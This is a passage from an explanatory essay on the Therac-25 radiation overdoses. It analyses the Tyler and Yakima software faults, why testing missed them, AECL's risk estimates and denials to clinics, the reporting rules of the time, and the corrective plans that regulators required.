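Lecture notes for a New York University computer science course (NYU, 2025) suggest that the programmer might have done this to save memory. The PDP-11 had an instruction for adding 1 to a byte, which presumably took less memory than one that stored a fixed value. This explanation is plausible for a computer with 32K of memory, but it is a guess.

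Class3 reached zero on one pass in 256, or about 0.4% of passes. Leveson and Turner report that the program ran Set-Up Test several hundred times while setting up a treatment, so Class3 would usually have reached zero at least once. They do not give the time between passes. If the program made one pass in each of the scheduler's 0.1-second cycles, Class3 would have reached zero every 25.6 seconds and stayed there for 0.1 seconds. That would be four or five times in a two-minute set-up.

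Most of these zeros did no harm because the program was still waiting for something else. According to Leveson and Turner, the overdose occurred because the operator gave the "set" command at the exact moment Class3 was zero. The program skipped the turntable check and went on to treatment with the mirror still in the beam path. The accelerator fired at 25 MeV with no target or scanning, and the mirror scattered part of the beam.

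AECL repaired the fault by making Set-Up Test store a fixed, nonzero value in Class3 on every pass, so the housekeeper task always ran the check.

Leveson and Turner call this fault "a type of race condition", and so does Feitelson in lecture slides based on their paper. NYU's *CS 202 Handout 8* (2026), a teaching reconstruction of the code, disagrees. It shows that the fault remains when the code is reduced to a single sequence of instructions with no second task.

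The handout's argument is better. In the Tyler fault, the outcome depended on when different tasks read and changed the shared variables. In the Yakima fault, Class3 went to zero on a fixed schedule whatever the other tasks were doing, and the operator's timing determined only whether this had any effect. The distinction matters because better synchronisation between tasks could have prevented the Tyler fault but would not have stopped a one-byte counter from overflowing.

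### Could a final check have caught both?

NYU's lecture notes argue that a single design change, checking that all the settings were consistent immediately before turning on the beam, would have prevented these accidents. In Tyler, the turntable was in the correct position for the corrected prescription. AECL's description does not specify what the turntable check compared the position with, but if it used the prescription, it would have found nothing wrong. A useful check would have had to compare the turntable position with the settings that Treat had sent to the accelerator.

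The program at Yakima already contained a check for a turntable in the wrong position, but a defect elsewhere in the program caused it to skip that check. A final consistency check would have made the Therac-25 safer, though a similar defect could have disabled it too if the check ran in the same software.

### What AECL's description leaves unexplained

The published account of the Tyler fault has at least three gaps. The first is in Leveson and Turner's pseudocode, where Magnet also tests for a change in mode or energy each time Ptime finishes. This test does not depend on the bending-magnet flag, so if the pseudocode is taken literally, the test would have caught the edit that Ptime missed. Their explanation makes sense only if Magnet's test used a result that Ptime had to update, as in the simplified version above.

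It is also unclear why slow corrections were safe. Once Datent had changed Tphase to 3, it did not run again. An operator who reached the command line, waited a minute and then changed "x" to "e" should therefore have produced the same mismatch. But Hager and AECL reproduced the malfunction only when they typed quickly. Some other part of the program, which the account does not mention, must have dealt with late corrections, perhaps by returning to data entry if the cursor left the command line during a later phase.

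The beam was unscanned even though the turntable's electron position put the scanning magnets in its path. The X-ray settings probably left the magnets switched off, since X-ray treatment does not use them. This would be consistent with the small area of the burns, but AECL's description does not cover it.

NYU's handout gives a different account of the Tyler fault from Leveson and Turner's, and labels it a "best guess". In the handout, the keyboard handler switches the completion flag off whenever the operator leaves the command line, so the second Tyler defect does not exist. Treat misses the signal that the operator has entered a new prescription because it is still setting the magnets. Both versions end with X-ray beam settings and a turntable in the electron position, so the general explanation holds whichever one is right.

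The explanation for the Yakima overdose is less certain. The turntable had been in the field-light position for some time, so earlier passes should already have switched on bit 9 of F$mal, and skipping the check once would not have switched it off. Something else must have cleared F$mal, either in every cycle or when the operator gave the "set" command.

It is also unclear why the turntable stayed where it was. The "set" command should have moved it back to the treatment position, and in Leveson and Turner's description Class3 controlled only the check. NYU's handout assumes that the program moved the turntable only if Class3 was not zero. That would explain why the mirror was still in the beam path when the operator pressed P and fired the beam a second time, but the published description does not confirm it.

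The low frequency of the accidents is also puzzling. If every "set" command from the field-light position had a 1 in 256 chance of triggering the fault, a clinic that set up 20 patients a day this way would have had an overdose about every 13 working days. Yet eleven Therac-25s had at most a handful of such accidents in several years. Either operators seldom used this sequence, or the fault needed some further condition that AECL did not describe.

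The two explanations also rest on different kinds of evidence. Hager and AECL could trigger the Tyler fault at will. AECL found the Yakima defect by examining the program after a week of checking the hardware, and the investigators could not reproduce the conditions that led to the overdose. The film from under the patient supports the conclusion that the turntable was in the field-light position, but it provides no evidence about the value of the Class3 counter. Leveson and Turner consider the explanation "fairly well established", which seems fair for the turntable's position but somewhat too strong for the counter's value.

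### Why testing was unlikely to find these faults

In a 1987 paper that Leveson and Turner quote, Miller of the FDA argued that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting within a very narrow time frame. The machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without an accident. The Tyler fault occurred only when an operator entered the wrong mode and corrected it within a few seconds, and someone testing whether the machine delivered prescriptions correctly would have had little reason to do that.

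The Yakima fault would have been harder still to find by using the machine. Assume that a tester knew the right sequence and that each attempt had a 1 in 256 chance of success. The probability of triggering the fault at least once in n attempts is

1 − (255/256)ⁿ

This gives a 32% chance of triggering the fault at least once in 100 attempts, and the tester would need 766 attempts to reach 95%. If the fault required some further condition, the tester would need more attempts. The tester would also have needed to watch the turntable or measure the beam, since the console displayed no dose when the fault occurred at Yakima.

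These figures apply to tests of the complete machine, which made up most of AECL's testing. Tests of individual subroutines could have been more effective. A test that ran Set-Up Test 256 times and checked Class3 after each pass would have exposed the overflow. To find the Tyler fault, testers could have used a simulated keyboard to correct the mode after a different delay in each run, from 0 to 10 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. This would have taken about 100 runs, but someone would first have had to think of testing editing speed.

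Another approach is to search systematically through possible orders of events. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) and *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) applied this method to simplified models of the Therac-25, and both found the machine vulnerable when the operator changed the mode.

Buckleton and colleagues doubt that reading the code would have been enough to find the fault. They print a shortened version of the three data-entry subroutines, with little in it besides the fault, and challenge readers to find it. None of the subroutines looks wrong on its own, and the fault becomes visible only when a reader follows the bending-magnet flag through several calls to Ptime.

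Buckleton and colleagues conclude that programmers find faults through testing or use rather than code review, and they count the Therac-25 as an example. They have a stake in the question, because they develop DNA software whose code defendants in criminal cases have asked to inspect. Their conclusion holds for the Tyler fault, which came to light when Hager tried to reproduce an overdose after two patients had been injured. The Yakima defect is a counterexample, because AECL found it in the code without reproducing it. But AECL was looking for the cause of a specific accident, and its earlier work on the code, including the repairs it was preparing after Tyler, had not revealed the overflow.

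By February 1987 the FDA knew of two more software defects. If an operator typed B and then tried to edit the prescription before pressing return, some of the cursor keys acted as the return key and started the exposure. If the operator entered a dose below a certain value, the program replaced it with a value from a "phantom table" without warning the operator. Investigators did not link either defect to a known injury.

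## The manufacturer's denials and risk figures

AECL had put numbers on the risk of computer errors more than two years before the first accident. In March 1983, a few months after the Therac-25 went on sale, it analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident. The analyst starts from a hazard, such as a beam of the wrong energy, and works back to its causes. Causes that must occur together meet at an AND gate. Causes that are each sufficient alone meet at an OR gate. For small probabilities the arithmetic is simple:

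AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂, if the failures are independent

OR gate: P ≈ p₁ + p₂

*Medical Devices* lists three assumptions that AECL made about the computer:

1. Extensive testing, on a hardware simulator and in the field, had reduced programming errors, and the analysis left out any that remained.
2. Software does not wear out.
3. Errors in running the program come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances, such as alpha particles and electromagnetic noise.

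The first assumption mattered most, and it was doubtful, since AECL had done little of its testing on a simulator.

The tree included computer errors, but apparently only those caused by hardware faults or random disturbances. AECL gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million. It justified neither number, and the published accounts do not give a unit, such as per hour or per treatment. In *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25*, Huff suggests that the numbers reflect the remote chance of random electrical errors. He adds that the analysts assumed the software's design was sound because much of the code had run for years on the older machines without detectable errors.

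"Computer selects wrong energy" was under an OR gate, so the computer alone could produce the wrong energy. The tree therefore showed a single point of failure, at least for beam energy, but the analysts had no reason to guard against it at a probability of 10⁻¹¹. Leaving a cause out of an OR gate is also a serious error, because the gate adds probabilities. If software defects had a 1 in 10,000 chance of selecting the wrong energy, the true total would be at least that high, however reliable the electronics were.

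After the accidents, AECL did a new analysis and assigned software failures a generic rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, Leveson and Turner report in *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to their article. If the 1983 figures were also hourly rates, the new rate was 25,000 times the old one for the wrong mode and ten million times the old one for the wrong energy. Leveson and Turner also object to the new rate, because a single number is unlikely to fit every kind of software error. But its size was at least plausible. If eleven machines each ran for 2,000 hours a year, that rate would produce about two software failures a year, and the Therac-25 had six known accidents in roughly its first four years.

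The Therac-25 reached American hospitals without rigorous testing by the FDA. AECL only had to show that the machine was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to a product already on the market. Huff calls the claim of equivalence optimistic, given how many of the safety mechanisms AECL had moved into software.

### Kennestone and Hamilton, 1985

Still, the Kennestone physicist, asked AECL in June 1985 whether the Therac-25 could operate in electron mode without scanning the beam to spread it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him that improper scanning was impossible. Ten months after that, Hager's tests at Tyler led AECL to reproduce an overdose from an unscanned electron beam.

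Tim Still, a physicist at one of the clinics, had not managed to make the machine deliver an overdose. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine article based partly on interviews with the clinics' physicists, describes him working late at the console after he saw the burn on the patient's back. Whenever he changed part of the prescribed treatment, the machine shut off the beam. He told colleagues and a professional organisation about the case anyway. According to Still, AECL then telephoned to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof. He was recalling the call nine years later, and Rose cites no document or second witness for it.

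AECL took the Hamilton accident in July much more seriously, sending an engineer and informing the FDA and the Canadian Radiation Protection Bureau. On 1 August, six days after the accident, it wrote to four US users. It told them to look at the turntable before every treatment to make sure the ion chamber was in place, and to stop if the machine displayed "H-tilt" with an incorrect dose. The letter did not mention that a patient had been injured. The FDA rated the resulting voluntary recall Class II, the category for products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have only a remote chance of causing serious harm.

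The engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, so they wired in the microswitch failure they suspected and found weaknesses in the position code and the locking plunger. AECL then changed the position code so that it still worked if any one switch failed, and had the software check that the switches registered when the turntable was moving. These were sensible improvements, but the engineers had shown only that a switch failure could cause the computer to misread the turntable's position, not that one had done so at Hamilton. AECL admitted to the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident". Its quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the microswitch were "inconclusive".

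AECL was far more confident with its customers. In September it wrote to them that its analysis of the hazard rate indicated an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", meaning that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner guess that AECL combined the failure probability of a microswitch, typically 10⁻⁵, with those of the other interlocks. A simple version of that calculation gives the same result. If one failed switch could defeat the old design, and the new one required two independent failures, the improvement would be

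10⁻⁵ / (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵) = 10⁵

This covers only accidents that start with a switch. If switch failures and software errors had each contributed 10⁻⁵ to the total risk, the modification would have reduced the total from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to just over 10⁻⁵, roughly halving it. If a software defect caused the Hamilton overdose, as Leveson and Turner think probable, the new switch logic may have done nothing to prevent another. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, an online version of the account, adds that such calculations typically involve many assumptions of independence.

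After modifying the machines, AECL told users that they could return to normal procedures. This ended the visual checks, the only turntable safeguard that did not depend on the software. AECL modified Yakima's machine on 5 and 6 September, and the first overdose there followed in December. If the turntable was in the field-light position then, as it was in the second Yakima accident, an operator who looked would probably have noticed that the ion chamber was missing. AECL brought the visual check back in January 1987, after the second accident.

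### The independent sensor and other requests

After the Hamilton accident, the Ontario Cancer Foundation hired an independent consultant, who concluded in September 1985 that the machine needed a way to verify the turntable's position independently of the computer. He suggested a potentiometer, a variable resistor whose output would change continuously as the turntable rotated. Unlike the microswitches, it could show where the turntable was between its three fixed positions.

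Symonds, then head of advanced X-ray systems at the Canadian bureau, also reviewed the design. He found fault with both the hardware and the software, and listed four changes the machine needed for minimum compliance with Canada's Radiation Emitting Devices Act. One was to suspend treatment after any dose-rate malfunction, so the operator could no longer resume by pressing P. On 8 November 1985 the bureau's director asked AECL to make changes based on this report. The bureau also asked that month for an independent interlock on the turntable's position. In January 1986 the Hamilton clinic's lawyer repeated the request for a potentiometer and reported four incidents there, which he described as continuing problems with the turntable.

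AECL changed the microswitches but installed no independent interlock at this stage. It kept the treatment pause but reduced the number of times an operator could resume from five to three. The lower limit would have made no difference in the later accidents for which a console record exists, because no operator in those accidents pressed P to resume more than once.

The two main requests would have helped in different accidents. An independent sensor could have prevented the second Yakima overdose if it blocked the beam without relying on the program that skipped the turntable check. It would have done little at Tyler, where only the beam settings were wrong. Suspending treatment could not have prevented the first burst in any of the accidents, but it would probably have spared two patients the second burst if AECL had applied it to the errors that appeared at Tyler in March 1986 and at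 Yakima in 1987.

AECL had little time to design and install a new interlock before the first Yakima accident, because the bureau had written only weeks earlier. But it had more than four months before the first Tyler accident and 14 months before the second Yakima accident. According to Symonds, the deficiencies were still outstanding when the Tyler accidents happened, and the bureau would have compelled AECL to correct them if those accidents hadn't changed everyone's priorities. Leveson and Turner give no reason for AECL's failure to comply, so it's unclear whether AECL had rejected the sensor or was still considering it.

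### How Yakima's staff ruled out an overdose

On 31 January 1986 the Yakima hospital wrote to AECL about the patient with the striped burn, and its staff also spoke by phone with AECL's technical support supervisor. He replied on 24 February that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25" or by operator error. He gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". He also wrote that AECL had told its Hazards Committee about the matter, as was its normal practice.

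The staff already had a reason to believe him. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had not suspected an overdose because AECL had added safety devices to the machine. He quoted the September letter and restated its five orders of magnitude as a 10,000,000 percent improvement. David Judd, a physicist at Yakima, gave Rose the same explanation: "Based on that letter we figured it couldn't be the machine."

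The inference was reasonable if the number was right. Suppose the staff had at first put the odds that the machine caused the burn at 1 to 1. Making a machine fault 100,000 times less likely would change those odds to 1 to 100,000, and almost any other explanation, including a heating pad, would then seem more likely. The staff could not test the figure themselves, and they knew of no other accident that might have made them doubt it.

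In her 2017 article, Leveson wrote that people seem to trust a calculated number more than actual experience. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, she found that someone had used a probabilistic risk assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because she looked only at accidents and so would have missed the assessments that turned out to be right.

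Engineers often reply that they cannot make safety decisions without such numbers. Leveson's counterexample is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing. The Navy lost a submarine about every three years before it set up the programme in 1963, and it lost no SUBSAFE submarine in the next 54 years. A safety programme can therefore do well without predicted probabilities, though it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from excluding them.

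### The same answer at Tyler

After the March 1986 accident, two AECL engineers could not reproduce Malfunction 54, and the one from the head office reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Hager says that when he asked about other overexposures, AECL staff, including the quality assurance manager, told him there had been none. The engineers suggested that an electrical fault had caused the accident, but independent tests soon ruled that out.

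This denial is less well documented than the one at Yakima, which AECL put in writing. Rose quotes an unnamed source at the Tyler hospital who also remembered AECL's people saying that the machine could not hurt anyone. But that source could be Hager, so the two accounts may not be independent.

| Date | AECL's statement | What AECL had already heard |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | To Kennestone: improper scanning is not possible | Still's question about an unscanned beam |
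| September 1985 | To users: safety has improved by at least five orders of magnitude | Still's question; the Hamilton injury |
| February 1986 | To Yakima: the machine could not have caused the damage, and there have apparently been no similar cases | The above, and the Kennestone lawsuit |
| March 1986 | To Tyler, by Hager's account: an overdose is impossible, and AECL knows of no others | The above, and Yakima's report |

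### What the reporting rules required

AECL's answers had so much influence partly because no clinic could see what was happening at the others. Ontario's physicists had heard about Hamilton from one another, but Rose found that none of them knew about Kennestone. The US reporting rule, which did not cover hospitals, had taken effect less than six months before the Kennestone accident. Hospitals rarely reported problems until Congress extended the requirement to them in 1990, according to *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

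The FDA's *Title 21 CFR 803* required a manufacturer to report once it received or became aware of information that "reasonably suggests" its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Still's telephone question might not have met that standard, since he asked what the machine could do. A lawsuit over a severe radiation burn seems much more likely to have met it. Yet Leveson and Turner found no sign that anyone reported the Kennestone accident to the FDA until after the Tyler accidents.

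Poor reporting was common at the time. The GAO told Congress in *Medical Devices: The Public Health at Risk* (1989) that only a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to file reports did so in any given year, by the FDA's own count. When the FDA first checked compliance, a third of the establishments it inspected did not know the reporting rule existed. But AECL knew how to contact the agency, since it had done so after Hamilton.

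The GAO also studied problems with ten kinds of device in hospitals. Staff reported only 51% of the problems to anyone outside the hospital, and they were less likely to report a problem if it had injured a patient. With so few reports reaching the FDA, the manufacturer was often the only organisation that could connect accidents at different hospitals. By February 1986 AECL had heard about three injured patients in three cities, while each clinic knew only about its own.

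### What AECL knew and what it intended

Accounts differ on when AECL learned of the Kennestone lawsuit. Leveson and Turner report that the patient filed it on 13 November 1985 and conclude that some AECL administrators must have known about the accident from then on. Tim Still put the filing in October and said that AECL received official notice in November. But in August 1986, AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the company had not received the lawsuit until March of that year. He wrote that nobody had reported the incident before then, "although some rather odd questions had been posed by Tim Still". Two months later, an FDA reviewer used the November date in an internal memo.

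If AECL's staff said at Tyler that they knew of no overexposures, as Hager claims, the statement was false even if the lawsuit arrived when AECL says it did. The company had known about the Hamilton injury since July 1985 and had told two governments about it. The letter to Yakima is more ambiguous. Rose suggests that "similar damage" may have referred to the striped pattern, which no earlier patient had shown. If so, the sentence was literally true but still badly misleading, because the hospital was trying to find out whether the machine could injure people.

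None of this proves that AECL lied. Huff found no evidence that news of the lawsuit reached the engineers and others who answered the later reports, and FDA investigators noted that AECL had no mechanism for following up suspected accidents. The technical support supervisor who wrote to Yakima may not have known about Kennestone. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation at Tyler if the quality assurance manager took part in that conversation. AECL's staff may also have believed that the new switches had solved the Hamilton problem and that it was no longer relevant.

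Still's account of the libel threat is the most direct evidence that AECL tried to keep the accidents quiet, but nobody has corroborated it. AECL denied having a policy of secrecy. When users complained in August 1986 that the company gave them too little information, its representative replied that it did not want to spread rumours. The lawsuits might have resolved the question, but the Kennestone patient's lawyer told Rose that AECL settled once he gave notice that he would question its staff under oath.

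AECL's engineers had some grounds for doubting that their machine was at fault. They had examined it after each accident they investigated and found it working, as had the clinics' own technicians and physicists. But they wrongly treated a failure to reproduce an overdose as proof that one was impossible, even though the faults depended on a few seconds of typing or the value of a counter. The company's claims became no more cautious after Tyler. In September 1986, four months before the second Yakima accident, it told the FDA that its planned repairs improved safety "by many orders of magnitude".

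In a later statement to Rose, AECL complained that the investigators, Leveson and Turner, had described some events inaccurately and had not given its medical division enough credit for responding quickly. AECL also said the accidents happened between 1986 and 1988, although three of the six took place in 1985. When Rose asked which parts of the article were wrong, AECL's spokesman declined to say.

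## The repairs and the investigators' conclusions

On 15 April 1986, four days after the second Tyler overdose, AECL sent every Therac-25 clinic instructions for a temporary repair. Staff were to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and hold the switch contacts open with electrical tape. Operators who made a wrong entry then had to reset the machine and retype the whole prescription.

This was a reasonable emergency measure, since a disabled key could not trigger the Tyler fault whatever the program did. But the letter, which Leveson and Turner reprint in full, did not explain the change, so a clinic that did not know the fault had burned two patients had little reason to tolerate the disabled key. The FDA had heard about the accidents from the Texas health department and was already investigating. On 2 May it told AECL that the letter described neither the defect nor its hazards, and implied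 that the inconvenience to operators outweighed the need to disable the key.

The FDA also declared the Therac-25 defective, told AECL to notify its customers again, and demanded a corrective action plan, a list of repairs that the agency had to approve. AECL submitted the first version in June 1986 and the fifth and last revision in July 1987.

### The first plan

The plan of 13 June 1986 had six items:

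1. Correct the defect behind the Tyler accidents.
2. Change the software so that it stops the beam after one high pulse.
3. Make all 64 numbered malfunctions suspend treatment instead of pausing it.
4. Add a circuit board that also stops the beam after one high pulse, without using the software.
5. Limit the editing keys to cursor up, backspace and return.
6. Update the manuals.

The fourth item already addressed more than the known bug. The new board would block the accelerator's trigger after the first high pulse, instead of waiting 0.3 seconds for three high readings, and only administrative staff could reset it.

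How much this would help depends on how many pulses the machine fired in those 0.3 seconds. If it fired 100 pulses a second and delivered 25,000 rads before it shut off, each of the 30 pulses would be about 830 rads, and stopping after the first would cut the dose to a thirtieth. The patient would still receive about four times a typical treatment dose on a small spot, so another safeguard was needed to prevent overdoses.

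The FDA agreed with the plan's general direction, but in July it asked for evidence that AECL did not have: the software's requirements, an analysis of how the changes would affect the rest of the program, and a test plan. AECL replied in September that no single test plan existed, because it had tested the hardware and software "separately and together over many years". An FDA reviewer complained in October that AECL had ignored the request. AECL supplied a test plan in November with Revision 1, which also added 12 software changes.

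By then AECL had backed away from the third item and wanted to keep the pause for some dose-rate and beam-tilt malfunctions. The FDA refused, arguing that the messages for these malfunctions came from the dose-measuring system and were therefore safety interlocks. It also insisted that AECL repeat its tests after every change to the software. AECL accepted the FDA's position on the pauses in Revision 2, on 22 December, 13 months after Canada's regulators had asked for much the same thing.

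### The second Yakima accident and the advice to stop

At the end of 1986, the plan still had no hardware interlock for the turntable. The second Yakima overdose, on 17 January 1987, showed why one was needed. AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the repairs planned after Tyler, which AECL had not yet installed, would have prevented the accident. Leveson and Turner do not say which repairs he meant. The claim is hard to accept for the single-pulse circuit, which relied on the ion chambers, because no ion chamber was in the beam path when the turntable was in the field-light position.

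On 3 February AECL announced four changes: new software to correct both the Tyler and Yakima defects, the hardware single-pulse circuit, a potentiometer to read the turntable's position independently, and a hardware interlock circuit for the turntable. The Hamilton clinic's consultant had recommended the potentiometer 17 months earlier.

A week later, the FDA ruled that the formal plan was insufficient without a hardware turntable interlock. It asked AECL to advise clinics to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment until the agency had approved an amended plan and AECL had completed it. Canada's regulators gave similar instructions, and AECL wrote to its customers on 20 February. Clinics could still treat a patient whose need outweighed the risk if they strictly followed the safety procedures.

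In an internal FDA memo of 18 February, the director of the Division of Radiological Products wrote that it was "impossible" for the agency to find all the software's potential failure modes. The existing plan could reasonably be expected to correct the Tyler defects, but the director was not confident that the system as a whole would protect patients from other faults. Another correction to the code would not remove that doubt, because the software might still contain faults that nobody had looked for.

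The advice to stop using the Therac-25 was not binding. The FDA could ask a manufacturer to recall a device but needed a court order to force a recall, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (1989). In May 1987 the agency rated the Therac-25 recall Class I, its most serious category. Only 48 of the 1,635 device recalls that began in fiscal years 1983 to 1988 received that rating.

### The users' group

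The clinics influenced the repairs more than they had influenced the original design. Therac-25 users formed a group, which first met in August 1986 at the annual conference of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Several users had already added hardware protection. The Vancouver clinic had installed an interlock that checked the electron gun's current. AECL called the interlock redundant, but the users disagreed, and they had a good case. X-ray mode needed about 100 times the current of electron mode, so a device that compared the current with the selected mode might well have stopped the Tyler overdoses.

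The Kennestone physicist, Still, listed eight major problems with the machine in the group's autumn newsletter and asked whether its safety relied too much on software interlocks. The FDA raised the same concern in its memo several months later.

The second meeting, in March 1987, brought together AECL, all the users with their technical and legal staff, and regulators from both countries. Symonds, the Canadian regulator, said that they reached a consensus in one day. The users drew up a prioritised list of changes and asked for an independent evaluation of the software, a printed audit trail and access to the source code. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL's quality assurance manager said that the company had tested its changes but not documented the tests, and that two outside experts had reviewed the software, though he could not name them. AECL also said that there was not enough memory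 for an audit trail and that it would not release the code.

AECL added three of the hardware changes that the users wanted, but made a fixed ion chamber optional for other clinics. Halifax had already installed one on its own, and Yakima was getting one. If "fixed" means that the chamber stayed in the beam path wherever the turntable was, it would have measured the beam that Yakima's console did not register.

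### What the final plan protected against

AECL's paperwork repeatedly contained mistakes. In April 1987 the FDA found that the description of the turntable interlock circuit had swapped "high" and "low" signals, so a circuit built that way could have worked backwards. In June a reviewer noticed that AECL's test data for the Tyler repair showed that editing the prescription had no effect on the beam, the opposite of what AECL wanted to prove. AECL's quality assurance manager could not explain this at first. He later said that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly and that he and others had seen the machine work properly.

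The FDA approved the plan in May, subject to final tests and an independent safety analysis. AECL issued the last revision on 21 July. The table lists the plan's main protections against an overdose. The last two columns are inferences from how the accidents happened, not test results.

| Protection | Depends on the software? | Effect on the Tyler fault | Effect on the second Yakima fault |
|---|---|---|---|
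| Corrections to the known defects | Yes | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Single-pulse shutdown in software | Yes | Stops the beam after one pulse | Probably none, with no ion chamber in the beam |
| Single-pulse shutdown in hardware | No | Stops the beam after one pulse | Probably none, for the same reason |
| Potentiometer with a visible position signal | No, but an operator must look at it | None, since the turntable matched the prescription | Shows that the turntable is in the wrong position |
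| Beam blocked in the field-light and intermediate positions | Unclear | None | Prevents it |
| Interlock between the bending magnet and the target and filter | Not stated | Prevents it if the interlock reads the magnet's actual setting | Prevents it |

The fifth row is unclear because AECL announced a hardware circuit in February, but its March revision listed a turntable interlock "in the software". The machine may have received both.

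The bending-magnet interlock was the only item in the plan that would have dealt with both accidents without knowledge of the specific bugs. The hardware single-pulse circuit came closest to a general safeguard, but it depended on an ion chamber being in the beam. The turntable interlock covered cases where the chamber was not in place. The final plan also suspended treatment after every interruption from the dose-measuring system, so operators who saw a misleading dose reading had to enter all the settings again and could no longer just press P.

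### The later safety analysis

The FDA's conditional approval required AECL to analyse the whole machine again. A June 1987 draft identified four potentially hazardous subsystems that the plan did not yet cover: beam scanning, energy selection, beam shutoff, and calibration or steering. AECL issued its final report in November 1988.

*Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes how AECL's analysts began by asking what would happen if each component failed. They treated any combination of software faults as one event and did not rely on the software to limit a problem it had started. Leveson and Turner call this approach reasonable and conservative. It also corrected the main error of the 1983 analysis, which had left out programming errors.

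The analysts then built new fault trees, using the generic software failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour that Leveson and Turner criticised. AECL justified the figure by citing the software's past performance. The analysts acknowledged that many results depended on it, but they argued, and Leveson and Turner agreed, that the trees still showed which failures could cause an accident on their own and which protections mattered most.

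A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the software produces a dangerous command at a rate of λ per hour, and an independent interlock fails to stop it with probability q. Then

accident rate = λ × q

If q is one in 1,000, the accident rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour when λ is 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per hour when λ is 10⁻². The interlock cuts the accident rate by a factor of 1,000 in both cases, so an engineer can judge its value without knowing λ. This holds only if the interlock is no more likely to fail when the software fails.

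AECL also hired an outside consultant to inspect the code that controlled the most dangerous functions. The consultant found the code for beam shutoff, symmetry control and dose calibration straightforward and saw no way it could fail. Leveson and Turner doubted that anyone could be so sure about any part of a program with this multitasking design. The final report did not say what method the consultant used or whether the inspection went beyond reading the code.

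The consultant also found no errors in the code for scanning and energy selection, but could not be highly confident in it because it was complex, it used many variables, and time was short. AECL therefore decided to add interlocks independent of the computer for these two functions. This was a sound response to an inconclusive inspection, because a failure in either function could kill a patient. The scanning interlocks gave the Therac-25 a kind of protection that the Therac-20 had always had.

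These two interlocks were the most important of ten further hardware changes, which AECL expected to finish by mid-1989. The advice against routine treatment was due to end in August 1987, so clinics may have used the machine for up to two years with the protections of the July 1987 plan but without the two interlocks.

Miller of the FDA drew a similar distinction in 1987. He could not be certain that AECL had found every software problem, and he expected more errors in this or other equipment, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. Leveson and Turner's 1993 list of known accidents contains none after January 1987, which is consistent with his view, though eleven machines are a small sample.

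### No single cause

The recall database that GAO used gives a simple explanation for the accidents: two software defects. Leveson and Turner thought such explanations misleading. If software error were the cause, they argued, the only ways to prevent similar accidents would be to write perfect software or to keep software out of dangerous machines. They listed four contributing factors:

1. AECL's management was inadequate and had no procedure for following up every reported incident.
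2. AECL had too much confidence in the software and removed hardware interlocks, which made the software a single point of failure.
3. Its software engineering was "presumably" below an acceptable standard.
4. Its risk assessments were unrealistic, and people trusted them too much.

Letters, memos and testimony support the first, second and fourth factors, but the third is partly an inference, as the word "presumably" indicates. Leveson and Turner did not rank the factors, which would be difficult with only six accidents on one company's machine. The factors would have mattered at different times. Better follow-up after Kennestone could have helped only later patients, while a suitable interlock could also have protected the first.

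Leveson and Turner also argued that correcting individual bugs was the wrong way to make the machine safe, because "There is always another software bug." They concluded that fixing each flaw as AECL found it had not solved the machine's safety problems. The sequence of events supports this conclusion. AECL had modified the microswitches after the Hamilton accident and disabled the cursor key after the Tyler accidents, and neither measure stopped the second Yakima overdose. But AECL had not yet installed all the repairs in the Tyler plan, so the Yakima accident did not test that plan.

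The investigators argued more broadly that safety is a quality of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself, and used the Therac-20 as their example. By the same reasoning, a reliable program can still be dangerous. *The Therac-25 Incidents* notes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

Miller and the investigators, Leveson and Turner, disagreed about how much the operator's screen and keyboard mattered. Miller's first lesson from the accidents was that making a machine easy to use can conflict with making it safe. Leveson and Turner accepted the conflict but called the interface a side issue. They were right about the cause of the first burst in each accident, since no change to the error messages would have prevented that burst. But the ease of resuming treatment probably doubled the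 second Yakima patient's dose, so the interface affected how badly people were hurt.

Leveson and Turner praised the FDA's response once it became involved, but they gave the users much of the credit for finding the problems and getting them fixed. They also quoted Rawlinson, a physicist at the Ontario Cancer Institute, who proposed that an independent panel analyse the safety of every new type of accelerator before hospitals in a region could use it. He wrote that individual physicists often tested the interlocks on a new machine, but few had the time or resources to assess its whole design.

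### Leveson's review in 2017

Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson reviewed their lessons and found that engineers had learned few of them. Overconfidence in software was still common, as was the belief that reused software must be safe. She found that audit trails had become routine, but they now produced so much data that engineers could miss a growing risk until after an accident. She also thought the FDA's later work on medical software had been weak, with more emphasis on reporting accidents than on preventing them. Her review is a short essay based largely on her own experience of investigations, so it shows that these problems persisted but not how common they were.

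Leveson wrote that almost all software accidents came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. In those accidents, the program did what its designers had specified, but the specification was unsafe. The Therac-25 was different because the Tyler and Yakima defects were coding errors. Better coding and testing might have prevented them, but would do little about an unsafe specification.

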